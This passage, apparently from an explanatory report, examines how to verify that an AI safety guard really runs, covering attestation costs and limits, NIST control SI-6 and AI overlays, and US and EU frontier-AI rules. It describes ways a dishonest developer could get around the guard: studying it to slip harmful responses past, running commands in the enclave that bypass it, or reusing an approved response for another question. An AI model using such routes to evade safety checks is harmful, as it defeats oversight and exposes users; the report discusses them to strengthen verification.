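With the protection, running the guard and generating responses took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server, and each signed document added about a tenth of a second. The user's check took only five thousandths of a second. The enclave also needed a larger computer, because the guard and all its supporting software have to fit in memory. That computer cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or roughly $140 a month instead of $8. A company selling to schools could easily afford that, but a hobbyist might not want to pay it.

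The proof shows that the guard ran, but Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising it as proof of safety. The guard can still misclassify content, so a response with a valid proof can be harmful. Llama Guard 3, one of the guards in their experiments, detected only 54% of the unsafe content in a set of examples, and only 59% of what it flagged was unsafe.

A dishonest developer can also study the public guard for ways to get harmful responses past it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof while it misleads its users. The agent might also exploit a weakness in the wrapper, for instance by running commands inside the enclave that bypass the guard. The researchers suggest limiting what the developer may load to text instructions that cannot run as code. Their deliberate breaks included neither attack.

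Two details of the experiments limit the proof further. The guard's language model ran on an outside service, so the hardware measured only the program that called the model. If the service replaced the model with a worse one, the measurement would stay the same. In the version built for a chat service, the second fingerprint covered only the response, so a dishonest developer could present an approved response to one question as the answer to another.

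Attestation and a known-bad input work well together. The school district could send the tutor a plain weapon request, confirm that the guard blocked it, and check the signed document for that refusal. Any later response with the same measurement came through the same wrapper and guard. This would largely settle whether the tested build is the one in use, provided the district also trusts any outside service the guard uses. Because the wrapper's code is public, an auditor can also read what it does when the guard crashes or returns nothing.

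### What control SI-6 requires

A supplier may say that it complies with a recognised security standard instead of describing its own test. The closest general requirement to a start-up self-test is control SI-6 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, also known as SP 800-53. Under SI-6, an organisation must:

- verify that the security and privacy functions it has chosen work correctly
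- do so at one or more chosen times, which can be changes of state such as start-up and restart, whenever an authorised user gives the command, or at a set frequency
- alert chosen people when a verification test fails
- shut the system down, restart it or take another chosen action when it discovers an anomaly

An organisation could use SI-6 to require a start-up blocking test by choosing the filter as the function, start-up as the time and shutdown as the response to a failure. But it could also choose a yearly check, with a repair ticket as the response. SI-6 does not specify how to verify that a function works, whereas FIPS 140-3 sets out particular self-tests for cryptographic modules. A customer who hears "we comply with SI-6" should therefore ask which functions, times and responses the supplier chose, and how it verifies that the functions work.

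FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, requires suppliers to verify security and privacy functions at start-up or restart, on command and at least monthly, with alerts to system administrators and security staff, according to Cloudaware's *SI-6 Security and Privacy Function Verification*. It does not specify how suppliers should respond to a failure. A customer of a cloud service that follows these rules can ask to see last month's result.

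NIST groups its controls into baselines, which are starting sets for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. STIGViewer's *Security and Privacy Function Verification* shows that SI-6 is only in the high baseline. An organisation that follows the moderate baseline does not have to apply SI-6 unless it chooses to add it or another rule requires it.

### NIST's overlays for AI systems

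NIST is adapting this catalogue to AI through overlays, each of which selects controls for one kind of system and explains how to apply them. The planned overlays cover generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and the work of AI developers. Organisations will be free to choose which of NIST's suggestions to adopt.

The project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems until 20 October 2026. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* attributes the change to an executive order of 29 September that directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Earlier documents keep the old wording, so readers may find both names.

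The newest draft on the project's page is still an annotated outline from January 2026 (NIST, 2026). It covers only predictive AI, such as a program that forecasts when a machine will need repair. NIST planned to publish full drafts of the first two volumes by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027.

The outline does not include SI-6 among its 11 example controls or the 48 more it proposes. SI-6 is also missing from the moderate baseline, which an organisation is assumed to have applied already. NIST describes the list as incomplete and has asked for suggestions, so a later draft could add SI-6. The volume on agents, where a start-up test of an AI monitor would matter most, has not yet been published.

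Some of the controls in the outline come close to a blocking test. One that NIST proposes requires an organisation to verify that a system behaves predictably when it receives invalid inputs, and another covers fail-safe procedures. Under a control on quality metrics, NIST writes that organisations are not expected to deploy a model that misses the metrics they have set. This resembles a test that must be passed before the system may run, but the metrics describe the model rather than an installed filter. NIST also recommends scanning for vulnerabilities at deployment and after significant changes to the model, and an organisation could run its blocking test at the same times.

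### What the laws ask developers to show

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and the laws share much of their wording. The main duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The laws would not cover the company behind the chemistry tutor if it only built its product on somebody else's model.

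*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025), *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) and the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) all require a large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They include expert-level help with a chemical weapon, so the framework can cover a weapons filter.

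The framework must describe ten topics, two of which bear directly on whether safeguards work: how the developer reviews whether its protections are adequate when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and how it uses third parties to assess how effective those protections are. With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The provisions on frameworks do not specify a test that a safeguard must pass or a pass mark.

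A developer's own promises therefore matter greatly. A developer whose framework says it will send known-bad requests by every route before a release must do so, but a framework that promises only "appropriate testing" leaves an outsider little to check. New York requires slightly more than the other two, because developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic.

Under the amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework. The original act allowed penalties ten times as large, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended law also creates an office that can write further rules and consider new reporting requirements, so New York could later ask for test results without passing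 another law.

All three laws forbid large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they carry out their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable under the circumstances. A company that reported passes from a broken test might claim this exemption. The laws do not specify whether it is reasonable to rely on a test that nobody has ever seen fail.

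*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that Illinois is the only one of the three to require an independent audit every year. The audits and the duty to have a framework both begin on 1 January 2028. The auditor must have technical expertise available, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result.

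The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. The report must also describe the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. Readers can check the methods section to see whether the auditor watched a safeguard block something or only read documents about it.

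The Illinois act gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The audit provisions do not mention a right to send test inputs or to break a safeguard on purpose, so an auditor who wants a live demonstration should have it written into the contract. If the developer commits to a start-up test in its framework, the auditor has a strong argument for seeing one, because the audit covers whether the developer follows its framework.

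In the European Union, developers of general-purpose AI models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice or by other suitable means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview says the European Commission can enforce the Act's rules for these models from 2 August 2026, for example by requesting information or access to a model.

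The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) treats risk assessment as continuing for as long as a model is in use. Companies that sign it recognise "the importance of continuously assessing" whether their protections are effective, which supports repeating a test after launch. But the chapter applies only to providers of models that pose systemic risks, not to others who build systems with those models, so a school that wants to know whether the chemistry tutor's filter is connected will still have to ask the company that sells the tutor.
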